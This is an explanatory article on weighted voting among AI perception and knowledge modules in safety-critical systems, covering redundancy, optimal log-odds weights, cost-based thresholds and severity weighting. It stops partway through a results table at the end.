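# Weighted voting among AI modules in safety-critical decisions, and how it fails when a module is wrong

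## What is a weighted vote among AI modules, and where is one used?

A weighted vote is a rule for turning several conflicting judgements into one action. Each component that has judged the situation gets a vote, the designers set each vote's weight beforehand, and the machine acts if the weighted total is large enough. Cars, aircraft and robots need such rules because they often carry several AI components that assess the same scene in different ways and sometimes disagree.

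A car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). The component that reads its camera reports a clear road. Another component, which combines camera, radar and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser light), reports an obstacle 80 metres ahead. A third compares the car's position with a stored map, which shows nothing at that spot. The car will reach the spot in less than three seconds, so it has to use these conflicting results to decide whether to brake.

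### The parts of the rule

Here, a module is a component that judges a situation and reports the result. The camera reader is a perception module because it interprets data from a single sensor. The component that combines data from several sensors is a fusion module. The component with the map is a knowledge module, a class that also includes stored traffic rules and language models.

Each module casts a vote, v. For a yes-or-no question such as braking, v is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A weight, w, multiplies the vote. The machine adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold, T:

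brake if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ ≥ T

Suppose the weights are 0.35 for the camera module, 0.45 for the fusion module and 0.20 for the map module, and the threshold for braking is 0.40 (all invented numbers). The weighted sum is 0.35 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.45. This is above 0.40, so the car brakes even though two of its three modules did not vote for braking.

The effect of the weights depends on the threshold. If the threshold is raised to 0.50, the same votes no longer make the car brake. Any two modules together now pass the threshold and no single module does, so the rule is an ordinary two-of-three majority and the unequal weights have no effect. At 0.40, the fusion module can trigger the brakes alone, while the other two can only do it together.

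Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, where the car brakes for something that is not there, but increases misses, where it fails to brake for a real obstacle. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is a whole number k, the formula becomes a k-of-n rule, under which the system acts when at least k of its n modules call for action.

A weighted vote can choose among more than two answers. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) uses three image classifiers to read road signs. The voting rule adds up the weights behind each possible sign and picks the sign with the largest total. A plain majority vote can fail here, because if the three classifiers name three different signs, no sign has more than half the votes and the system has no output. Unequal weights break the tie in favour of the classifier that the designers trusted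 most, whether or not it is right.

### Hard and soft votes

The vote in the car was a hard vote, which counts only each module's single answer. A soft vote adds up the probabilities that the modules report. Here is the same scene under both, with invented probabilities that there is an obstacle:

| Module | Weight | Hard vote | Weight × vote | Probability | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
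| Camera | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Fusion | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.315 |
| Map | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Total | | | 0.45 | | 0.36 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the car brakes under the hard vote but not under the soft vote, because the fusion module's confidence was only 70%. If low sun dazzles the camera and its module reports 0.30 instead of 0.10, its hard vote is still 0, but the soft total rises to 0.43, so the car brakes under the soft vote too.

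So a soft vote uses doubt that a hard vote discards. This helps only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that a module is right in about 70% of the cases where it outputs 70%. Gao and colleagues warn that the scores may be badly calibrated. If the modules are of different types, their scores may not even be the same kind of number, such as 0.10 from a neural network and 0.05 from a map lookup.

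### Voting on judgements and merging data

A vote takes place after each module has reached its own conclusion, but engineers can also combine sensor data earlier. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025), a review of fusion methods for vehicles, sorts these methods by stage. Data-level fusion merges the raw measurements before interpreting them. Feature-level fusion first uses a neural network to turn each sensor's data into features, which are numerical descriptions of what is in the data, and then merges those. Decision-level fusion makes a separate prediction, z, from each sensor's data and then combines the predictions with a function G, written Z = G(z₁, …, zₘ), which can be a weighted vote.

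Voting late, after each module has made its own decision, loses information. For example, a radar echo and an edge in the camera image may appear at the same spot, each too faint for its own module to report an obstacle. A hard vote counts two noes, whereas a network that merges features could detect that the two traces coincide. This is probably a large part of why feature-level fusion is, according to Wei and colleagues, the most widely used kind. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the same preference among recent camera-radar models. It describes late fusion as modular and easy to extend, but with weaker alignment between the sensors. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) holds that no level is best everywhere, but it recommends merging features inside a single vehicle and exchanging finished detections between vehicles.

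Designers therefore usually combine a camera with a radar by some method other than voting. Voting makes more sense one level up, among modules that have no features in common, such as a road map and an image network, or that designers want to keep separate so that each can check the others. Even these modules can be less separate than they look. In the example car, the fusion module has already used the camera's data, so the camera affects two votes, and dirt on the lens can spoil both.

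### Why mixed modules are harder to combine than copies

Three identical computers that process the same input should produce the same output, so a voter only has to check whether their outputs match. Outputs from different kinds of modules are harder to compare.

A 0 from the map module looks the same as a 0 from the camera module, but it is much weaker evidence because the two modules check different things. A map records roads, kerbs and bridges. It cannot show a ladder that fell off a van a minute ago, so an empty spot on the map is almost no evidence that the road is empty.

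The modules' outputs also come in different forms. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several diverse AI modules side by side and having them agree on each action, using methods that keep a group of computers consistent when some send arbitrary or false messages. It suggests first converting all outputs to a common set of options, such as "brake", "continue" and "swerve left". That works, but someone has to decide how near an obstacle must be before a distance in metres becomes a vote to brake, and that rule can be as wrong as any module.

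Even when detectors are of the same type, a system has to match their outputs before it can count votes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) describes the usual procedure for detectors that draw boxes around objects. The system groups boxes that have the same label and overlap enough, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Then it applies a rule: keep an object if any detector found it, if at least half did, or if all did. In one of the paper's examples, two detectors view a scene with a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bike and neither finds the dog. The "any" rule returns the person and the bike, the "all" rule returns only the person, and none of the rules returns the dog.

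Timing is another problem. At 30 metres a second, a report that is a tenth of a second old is off by three metres. deVadoss and Artzt want every module to work from the same input, and describe a lock-step scheme in which all modules process one frame and wait for agreement before they start the next. The system can then run only as fast as its slowest module.

The modules go wrong in different conditions. Wei and colleagues rate cameras as poor in both rain and fog, lidar as medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar as high in both, though radar's resolution is too low for detailed classification. A module's competence, meaning the probability that it is right in the current conditions, therefore changes with the weather, and a fixed weight doesn't account for that change.

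Together, these differences regularly produce disagreements that do not matter. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper on architectures for automated driving, names this as the main drawback of majority-style designs with mixed perception functions. Small, harmless discrepancies can make the car switch to its fallback channel and stop. A voter for mixed modules therefore has to tolerate some disagreement, but any tolerance can also let a real error go undetected.

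### From three circuits to learned models

The idea comes from hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, took a concept they credit to John von Neumann, in which three identical circuits do the same job and a voting circuit passes on the majority output. The outputs are binary and there are three of them, so there is always a majority. If each circuit works with probability R, and the voter never fails, the trio works when all three circuits do or when exactly two do:

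R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.9 this gives 0.972, which cuts the failure rate from 10% to 2.8%. For R = 0.5 it gives 0.5, which is no improvement, and for lower values of R the trio is less reliable than a single circuit. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy improves parts that are already reliable but is of little use for unreliable ones. They also stated their assumption that the three circuits fail independently.

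O'Leary (1994), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, traces the same arithmetic to Condorcet, who used it in 1785 to study group decisions. If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, but this falls to about 10% if each voter is right only 30% of the time.

Running several copies of a program does not protect against its bugs, because every copy contains them. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification, without contact, and the machine compares the results as it runs. They conjectured that working separately would make identical faults much rarer, but using the formula above requires the stronger assumption that faults are fully independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*,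 conclude that this assumption is untenable, though they accept that diversity brings some gain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports similar results for programs written by AI. Their failures were not independent, yet majority votes among three versions cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131.

Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the scheme to learned models. Diversity can come from the models, which may differ in algorithm or training data, or from the inputs, such as two cameras at different angles. Machida kept the architecture of triple redundancy but expressly dropped the assumption that errors are independent. The paper defines α as the share of the better model's errors that the other model also makes on the same input. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, independent errors would coincide in 4%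 of cases, but with α = 0.5 they coincide in 10%. The two-model system in this calculation fails only if both models are wrong, so the calculation leaves out how a voter would pick the right answer when the two disagree.

### Why designers fix the rule in advance

A local decision, which the machine makes on the spot without asking an outside authority, leaves no time for deliberation. A weighted vote takes almost no time, since it needs only three multiplications and a comparison. By contrast, the agreement protocol that deVadoss and Artzt recommend for high assurance needs three phases, and in two of them all the modules exchange messages. They think this overhead may be acceptable for a group of four or seven modules.

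A fixed rule also makes a decision easy to check afterwards, because an investigator can recompute it by hand from the votes, weights and threshold. In *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024) likewise note that when language-model agents vote, a record of each agent's vote lets people trace which agents were responsible for an outcome. They also warn that some agents may end up with most of the decision rights.

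Certification is perhaps the strongest reason to combine AI modules by voting. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the requirement for safety-critical systems at around one failure per hundred million hours and argues that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it, because they are opaque and learn their behaviour from data. The rule that combines their outputs can be transparent. Three modules that each cast a yes-or-no vote can produce only eight patterns, and an engineer can write down what the car does in each. Keeping the voter simple helps because every decision passes through it. Lyons and Vanderkulk multiplied each circuit's reliability by that of its voting circuit, so an unreliable voter can cancel the gain from redundancy.

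O'Leary describes voting as an efficient approximation to a full decision analysis, which would choose the policy with the best expected result. The full analysis would take into account, among other things, the prior odds of an event. O'Leary calculates that if an event has a one-in-ten chance of being present, a report of it from a source that is right nine times in ten is correct only half the time. A fixed vote accounts for rarity, fog or the harm a collision would cause only as far as its designers built them into the weights and threshold beforehand.

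### Present uses

The survey *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026) lists voting, weighted decision rules and Bayesian inference among the methods that autonomous vehicles, mobile robots and drones use to combine the outputs of their sensors and classifiers. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a two-of-three vote on braking and a related, somewhat more complicated scheme in BMW's Personal Pilot L3. In research, *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) places a voter inside a vehicle's AI perception path and keeps a separate path without AI as a fallback. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) requires at least two different sensor sources to detect any object in the zone close to the car. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes treating a situation as safe when a majority of the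 sensing subsystems detect no danger.

The two-of-three braking vote, the two-source requirement and the 2017 majority rule all give each channel the same weight, and designers put their effort into setting the threshold. Unequal weights are harder to justify, and Gao and colleagues note that no standard procedure exists for choosing them.

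## Which weights give the fewest errors?

If designers know how often each module is right, they can calculate the best weights with a formula. *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) derives it for groups whose members share a goal but differ in ability. One example in the paper is a firm run jointly by its heads of production, marketing and personnel, which is somewhat like a car with camera, fusion and map modules.

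For a yes-or-no question, a module that is right with probability p should get the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here ln is the natural logarithm and p / (1 − p) is the odds that the module is right, which is why the weight is called a "log-odds weight". The threshold T is half of the total weight, so the car brakes if the votes for braking add up to more than T.

A module that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, because its vote is no better than a coin toss. A module that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote for braking counts as evidence against braking. The weight grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. It is 2.2 for a module that is right 90% of the time, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) consider negative and unlimited weights impractical in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, and also study weights that have to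 be non-negative or add up to 1.

Shapley and Grofman (1984) give the same theorem in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*. After Shapley proved it, they learned that the mathematics already existed in other fields. The earliest source they cite is William Pierce's 1961 thesis on redundant digital systems, so the formula is about as old as Lyons and Vanderkulk's paper on triple redundancy. Pierce also helped propose an "adaptive vote-taker" for hardware with defective parts, in *Birth, Life, and Death in Microelectronic Systems* (Widrow, Pierce and Angell, 1961).

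### Where the formula comes from

Suppose that a hazard and a clear road are equally likely, so the odds of a hazard start at 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies these odds by one factor for each vote:

new odds of a hazard = old odds × P(vote if hazard) / P(vote if clear)

A module with competence p votes for braking with probability p if there is a hazard and 1 − p if there is none. Its vote for braking therefore multiplies the odds of a hazard by p / (1 − p), and its vote against braking divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each vote for braking adds w = log(p / (1 − p)) and each vote against it subtracts w. If the sum is positive, a hazard is more likely than not and the car should brake.

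No other rule makes fewer errors with the same votes, because this rule picks the likelier answer for every possible pattern of votes. For this reason, *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists this result as a corollary of Bayes' theorem. In machine learning, the rule is called naive Bayes.

The derivation multiplies the factors, which is correct only if the modules err independently, meaning that for a given true state of the road, an error by one module doesn't change the probability of an error by another. The example car violates this condition because its fusion module uses the camera's data, so the formula counts some of the evidence twice. The assumption of equal starting odds matters less. If hazards are rare, or if a miss is worse than a false alarm, the threshold changes but the weights stay the same. Berend and Kontorovich (2018), in *Consistency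 of weighted majority votes*, regard independence as the only truly restrictive assumption of the two, since engineers can estimate from data how common hazards are.

The designers also have to know p, but in practice they have only an estimate from past conditions. Finally, using a single p for each module assumes that the module recognises hazards and clear roads equally well, which is not true of a map.

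### The example car with the best weights

Suppose that in normal conditions the fusion module is right 95% of the time, the camera module 85% and the map module 75%. These are invented numbers, and the calculation treats the errors as independent. The weights are then

- fusion: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- camera: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73
- map: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

The camera and map modules have a combined weight of 2.83, less than the fusion module's 2.94, so they can never outvote it. The best weighted vote therefore always follows the fusion module's recommendation and is right 95% of the time, compared with 94.6% for a plain two-of-three majority.

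The table shows where the difference comes from. Each row holds two cases in which the voter receives the same votes. For example, if the fusion module votes for braking and the other two vote against it, either the fusion module is right or the other two are.

| Modules that are right | Probability | Modules that are right in the opposite case | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60.56% | None | 0.19% |
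| Fusion and camera | 20.19% | Map only | 0.56% |
| Fusion and map | 10.69% | Camera only | 1.06% |
| Fusion only | 3.56% | Camera and map | 3.19% |

A voting rule can be right in only one of the two cases in each row, so the best rule always picks the more probable one. Berend and Kontorovich use this pairing to prove the theorem. Majority voting differs from the best rule only in the last row, where it picks the case with probability 3.19% instead of the one with probability 3.56%.

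The optimal weights therefore remove the redundancy. The car's designers could disconnect the camera and map modules without changing any decision, and every error of the fusion module becomes an error of the car. Under a plain majority vote, the camera and map modules correct the fusion module in 3.19% of all cases, which is almost two-thirds of its errors, but they wrongly overrule it slightly more often than they correct it.

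I think an engineer would consider a gain of 0.4 percentage points in accuracy too small to justify making a safety-critical machine depend entirely on one component.

 

The advantage is also narrow. It disappears if the fusion module is right less than 94.4% of the time, because the other two modules together then outweigh it and a simple majority vote becomes the best rule.

Abramowitz and Mattei give a similar case with five experts, who are right 60%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the time. Under the optimal weights, the best expert decides alone and is right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a vote with equal weights. Under a third rule, the other four can overrule the best expert, but only if they all agree. This check lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 89.8%.

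With three modules that are all better than chance, letting the best module decide alone is optimal if its weight exceeds the other two combined. Otherwise, a simple majority vote is optimal. Sapir (1998), in *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence*, calculated how often each rule is optimal if the log-odds weights are drawn at random from an exponential distribution. For three modules, following the best one is optimal in 75% of cases and the majority in 25%. For five modules, the figures are 31% and 1%, and one of five intermediate rules is optimal in the remaining 68%. Designers do not pick modules at random, so these figures do not predict how often each rule would be optimal in real cars, but they show that the formula often lets one module decide alone.

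A rule can also be slightly worse than the best one without much harm. Grofman and colleagues report that optimal weights seem to do little better than a simple majority vote, especially in large groups.

### When the weights help

Weighting is most useful when no module dominates but the modules still differ widely in accuracy. Shapley and Grofman consider five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than one of the stronger members alone, but the optimal weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under that vote, the two stronger members decide when they agree, and a majority of the three weaker ones decides when they don't.

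A module's weight depends only on its own competence, but its influence also depends on the other modules. Suppose the example car gets a fourth module that is right only 60% of the time, with a weight of 0.41. The three weaker modules now have a combined weight of 3.24 and can outvote the fusion module if they all agree. The vote's accuracy rises from 95% to 95.5%, although the new module is the worst of the four and the other weights are unchanged.

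Many sets of weights produce the same decisions because they let the same combinations of modules win. In Shapley and Grofman's five-person example, the formula gives weights of about 0.39 for each strong member and 0.07 for each weak one, but 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15 work equally well. With three to five modules, an engineer can list all the combinations and calculate the error rate exactly. Berend and Kontorovich also give an upper limit on the error rate, e^(−Φ/2), where Φ is the sum of (p − ½)w over all modules. For the three-module car this limit is 33%, far above the actual 5%, so it is more useful for large groups.

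### Separate weights for "hazard" and "clear" votes

A module can be good at one kind of answer and bad at the other. Its hit rate, h, is the share of real hazards that it reports, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of clear situations in which it reports a hazard. Bayes' rule then gives each vote its own value:

- a "hazard" vote adds ln(h / f)
- a "clear" vote adds ln((1 − h) / (1 − f)), which is a negative number for any useful module

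In *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, Chair and Varshney (1986) derived the rule for systems with several sensors. The rule requires two error rates for every module, and *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* describes these rates as not readily available in practice.

Suppose the map module reports 51% of real hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear roads. If hazards and clear roads are equally common, it is still right 75% of the time. Each of the other two modules is as accurate on hazards as on clear roads.

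| Module | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | "Hazard" vote | "Clear" vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 95% | 5% | +2.94 | −2.94 |
| Camera | 85% | 15% | +1.73 | −1.73 |
| Map | 51% | 1% | +3.93 | −0.70 |

The map module's single weight of 1.10 was too low for its "hazard" votes and too high for its "clear" votes. With separate weights, a "hazard" vote from the map is the strongest vote in the car. If the camera module agrees, the two outvote the fusion module by 5.67 to 2.94. The fusion module alone can still trigger the brakes but can no longer prevent braking. The car's accuracy rises to 96.0%. It now misses 2.8% of hazards instead of 5%, while false alarms rise only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

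The contrast is sharper for a map that reports only 5% of hazards, with false alarms in 0.1% of clear situations. It is right 52% of the time, so a single weight would be about 0.1 and its votes would barely count. But its rare "hazard" votes should get a weight of 3.9, and its "clear" votes 0.05.

One number per module is therefore too few. Designers can still write the rule as a sum with one weight per module if they put the second number into the threshold. Each weight is then the difference between the module's two values, which gives 5.89 for fusion, 3.47 for the camera and 4.64 for the map, with a threshold of 5.38. This rule produces the same decisions as the car's original invented weights with a threshold of 0.40. But the threshold now depends on which modules are working. If the map module fails and sends nothing, a voter that keeps the old threshold counts the missing vote as "clear".

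For identical sensors, the calculation reduces to a k-of-n rule, in which the system acts when at least k of its n sensors report a detection. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, work through an example with four sensors that each have a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the system acts on any two reports, its hit rate is 99.95% and its false-alarm rate is 1.4%. With the sensors' raw data instead of their votes, it could reach a hit rate of 99.98% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so most of the loss from voting in this example is in extra false alarms. They also prove that a system needs at least three identical sensors to raise the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate.

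Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the theorem from votes to other inputs, such as degrees of belief, so the same reasoning applies to soft votes. If a module's probabilities are calibrated and hazards and clear roads are equally common, a report of probability q should add its log-odds, ln(q / (1 − q)), to the total. In the earlier soft vote, the weighted average of the three probabilities was 0.36, but adding their log-odds gives a probability of only 1.3%. Much of the confidence that the road is clear comes from the map, which cannot show a fallen ladder and has no basis for reporting 0.05. If it reports 0.50 instead, which indicates no evidence either way, the result is 21%.

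### More than two options

A car may have to choose between braking, continuing, swerving left and swerving right. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, extend the theorem to K options, for combining the answers of several language models. A model that is right with probability x gets the weight

w = ln((K − 1) × x / (1 − x))

The factor K − 1 appears because a wrong model could pick any of K − 1 wrong options. If its errors are spread evenly over them, each wrong option has a probability of (1 − x) / (K − 1). With two options, the formula is the same as before.

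Extra options make agreement more informative, because two modules that err independently will often choose different wrong answers. With four options and the same competences, the example car's weights become 4.04 for fusion, 2.83 for the camera and 2.20 for the map. The camera and map modules now outvote the fusion module if they agree, which restores the redundancy that the best weights removed from the yes-or-no vote. The weighted vote is right 97% of the time.

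Ai and colleagues shuffle the answer labels at random, which ensures that errors spread evenly. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the letters A to D are interchangeable. A car's options, such as "brake" and "swerve left", have fixed meanings, and a module may confuse some of them far more often than others. Designers who have measured these confusions can calculate a separate value for each combination of reported and true answer, as with hits and false alarms.

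Equal weights are optimal if all models are equally accurate and err independently. If their accuracies differ, the optimal vote beats each individual model unless one model's weight is at least as large as all the others combined. Ai and colleagues simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. With two options, equal weights gave 85.1% accuracy, worse than the best model's 90.3%, and optimal weights gave 91.4%. With ten options, equal weights gave 95.5% and optimal weights 96.8%, while the best model stayed at about 90%.

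Gains on real questions were smaller when the models were similar in ability. The researchers estimated each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed, without using the correct answers. For four strong models, weights based on these estimates raised accuracy over equal weights from 72.2% to 73.7% on a set of preference judgements, from 89.3% to 90.4% on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and from 85.2% to 85.8% on predictions of who would drop out of a maternal health programme. The largest improvement across all the combinations of strong and weak models they tried was 14.2 percentage points. A car's modules probably differ more in competence than four strong language models do, so weighting may matter more in a car. However, the experiments did not test modules that work from different kinds of data.

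On MMLU, the best single model scored 91.0%, higher than the weighted vote. If the weights were correct and the models' errors were independent, this could happen only by chance. Shared errors are a likely reason, since at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer on 13,886 questions. Adding four weaker models from the same families lowered the weighted vote's accuracy on all three datasets, although under the theorem's assumptions an extra voter cannot make the vote less accurate.

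## How should the seriousness of a mistake enter the vote?

The log-odds weights make errors as rare as possible, but they count every error the same. Braking for a plastic bag is one error, and so is driving into a stalled lorry. Designers who want the vote to reflect the difference can do three things, and "criticality weighting" can mean any of them:

- give less weight to modules whose errors tend to be dangerous
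- give extra weight to one module that looks out for safety
- keep the weights and move the threshold, depending on how costly misses and false alarms are

Moving the vote's threshold is the only way to account for the seriousness of a mistake that follows from the theory behind the weights. Changing the weights can work in practice, but it can also reduce the influence of the module with the best evidence.

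### A threshold based on costs

Let C_miss be the extra harm from driving on when there is a hazard, and C_false the extra harm from braking when the road is clear. Suppose that after the vote the probability of a hazard is q. Driving on then has an expected cost of q × C_miss, and braking has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_false. Braking is the better choice if

q / (1 − q) > C_false / C_miss

The left-hand side is the odds of a hazard after the vote. Taking logarithms, as in the derivation of the weights, and moving the prior odds (the odds before any module has voted) to the other side gives

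brake if E > ln(C_false / C_miss) − ln(prior odds of a hazard)

Here E, the summed evidence, is the total weight of the modules that vote for braking minus the total weight of those that vote against it. If the costs are equal and the prior odds are even, the right-hand side is 0 and the rule is the same as the one in the previous section.

The modules' weights stay the same however serious a mistake would be. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), which combines several detectors of infection in newborn babies, adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the sum as a constant term, which acts like an extra module that always votes the same way. In economics, *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives a general form of the best rule for committees.

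Suppose the example car meets a hazard in 1 of every 1,000 moments, so the logarithm of the prior odds is −6.9. If a miss is 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm, ln(1/1,000) is also −6.9, so the rarity of hazards and the seriousness of missing one cancel out, and the threshold is almost exactly 0. If a miss is 100,000 times as serious, the threshold falls to about −4.6, and an alarm from any single module triggers braking.

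The table shows all eight vote patterns, with weights of 2.94 for fusion, 1.73 for the camera and 1.10 for the map. The last two columns give the error rates of a car that brakes for that row's pattern and every pattern above it. Both the weights and the error rates assume that the modules' errors are independent.

| Modules that vote for braking | Summed evidence | Car brakes if a miss costs more than this many false alarms | Share of hazards missed | False alarms, as a share of clear moments |
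|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +5.78 | 3 | 39.4% | 0.2% |
| Fusion and camera | +3.58 | 28 | 19.3% | 0.8% |
| Fusion and map | +2.31 | 99 | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| Fusion only | +0.11 | 894 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Camera and map | −0.11 | 1,117 | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| Camera only | −2.31 | 10,049 | 0.8% | 19.3% |
| Map only | −3.58 | 35,853 | 0.2% | 39.4% |
| None | −5.78 | 322,677 | 0% | 100% |

If misses and false alarms were equally serious, the threshold would be +6.9 and the car would never brake. Hazards are so rare that even when all three modules call for braking, the probability of a real hazard is only 24%.

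In the previous section, the best vote always followed the fusion module. The table shows that this holds only if a miss is between 894 and 1,117 times as serious as a false alarm. Below this range, another module must agree with the fusion module before the car brakes. Above it, the camera and map modules can together trigger the brakes without the fusion module. A realistic ratio will therefore usually restore some of the redundancy that the log-odds weights removed.

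At a ratio of 100,000, the car misses only 0.2% of hazards but brakes in 39% of clear moments, which makes it unusable. The formula gives this answer because it treats every false alarm as equally harmful, whereas a car that keeps braking in motorway traffic is likely to be hit from behind. The modules are also too inaccurate for such a high ratio, and a different threshold can't fix that. Above a ratio of 322,677, the car brakes even when no module reports anything, which implies that a car with these modules should not be driving.

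The answer depends as much on the modules' error rates as on how serious each mistake is. With the table's single weight of 1.10 for the map, an alarm from the map alone is enough only if a missed hazard is at least about 36,000 times as serious as a false alarm. With the previous section's separate values for "hazard" and "clear" votes, that ratio drops to about 2,100.

### Setting a limit on false alarms instead

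*A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that the cost-based rule requires the sensors' error rates, the prior probabilities and the costs. It offers the Neyman-Pearson rule as an alternative, which limits false alarms and detects as many hazards as possible within that limit. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) gives the same weighted sum for both rules, so designers who switch between them change only the threshold.

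*Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) took this approach with four modules that judged whether a phone was in its owner's hands from writing style, app use, web browsing and location. The researchers did not have the prior probabilities, so they set the threshold by fixing an error rate. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* likewise describes setting a system-level threshold to meet a chosen false-alarm rate.

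But a limit on false alarms still implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose the car's designers allow false alarms in at most 1% of clear moments. The best rule within this limit is to brake only if the fusion and camera modules both vote to brake, and the car then misses 19% of hazards. This is also the best rule if a miss is between 28 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The designers have therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that a miss is less than 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

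### Milder responses and ladders of rules

A machine can also respond in more than one way. Suppose that lifting off the accelerator averts half as much harm as hard braking but does only a hundredth as much harm if the road is clear. The threshold for lifting off is then lower than the threshold for hard braking by ln(50), or about 3.9. If the threshold for hard braking is 0, the car slows gently whenever any one module reports a hazard, and brakes hard only if the fusion module also reports one. This makes frequent false alarms much less of a problem, since most of them now only slow the car slightly.

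*AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) uses graded responses of this kind. It is a simulator for testing assistants that warn pilots and air traffic controllers of conflicts, such as two aircraft cleared to use the same runway. Its example assistant has one module that looks for aircraft in camera images, another that transcribes radio messages, and a third that reads the positions aircraft broadcast. The assistant's alerts rise in seriousness from "advisory" through "caution" to "warning".

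If the speech module's confidence is below 0.8, the assistant asks for clarification. Otherwise it checks a ladder of rules:

- The pilot repeats an instruction wrongly and there is activity on the runway: caution.
- The runway is occupied and another aircraft is at most eight seconds away or arriving: warning.
- It is unclear which aircraft an instruction was for and there is activity on the runway: caution.

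Only if none of these rules applies does the assistant fall back on a weighted score:

S = 0.50 × vision + 0.35 × speech + 0.15 × context

Each term is between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.75 produces a caution, and a score of at least 0.50 produces an advisory. Strong visual evidence alone is enough for an advisory. Speech and context together can contribute at most 0.50, the same maximum as vision alone. A caution requires both vision and speech, because the score cannot exceed 0.50 without vision or 0.65 without speech.

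The score can never produce a warning, which is the most serious alert. A warning comes only from a specific combination of facts that the designers wrote down beforehand, which makes it easy to explain and check. The drawback is that a combination the designers didn't foresee can trigger at most a caution, even if it is just as dangerous.

The weights have little support. Garib and colleagues chose the confidence limits for speech and vision by trial, to balance missed detections against nuisance alerts, but they did not compare the weights with any others. They tested the assistant only on runway conflicts, with ten runs for each type, and they report delays rather than rates of misses and false alarms. The first warning came an average of 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Transcribing speech took 5.9 seconds and detecting objects in images took 0.4, so the assistant may have to work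 for several seconds without the speech module, which holds 35% of the weight. The example car reaches the obstacle in less than three seconds, so it could not wait for a module that slow.

### Less weight for modules that make dangerous errors

Gao and colleagues built the seriousness of a mistake into the weights using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and score each one. The score is usually the product of three ratings, for how likely the failure is, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect. Gao and colleagues left out detection because the car reacts to road signs immediately. Their worksheet lists eight kinds of failure, including late output and a blocked camera, but the weights reflect only one, mistaking one sign for another.

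They gave each possible mistake a severity level. Level 0 poses no safety risk, level 1 has minor effects and level 2 could lead to a serious accident. These levels have scores of 0, 1 and 10. A model's risk score is the sum, over all possible mistakes, of

probability of the mistake × severity score

The model's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score, and the three weights add up to 1.

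The researchers split 12,630 test images of German road signs in half, using one half to set the weights and the other to measure the results. AlexNet, the weakest of the three classifiers, received a weight of 0.126, VGG16 received 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 received 0.573. Later they made a new random split and also tested the voting rules on images with small changes designed to mislead a classifier. The simpler of the two attacks changes the image in one step and the stronger one in ten.

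The table gives the number of severe (level 2) errors among 6,315 images. Both attack columns show results for the milder of the two attack strengths tested.

| Rule | First split | New split | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
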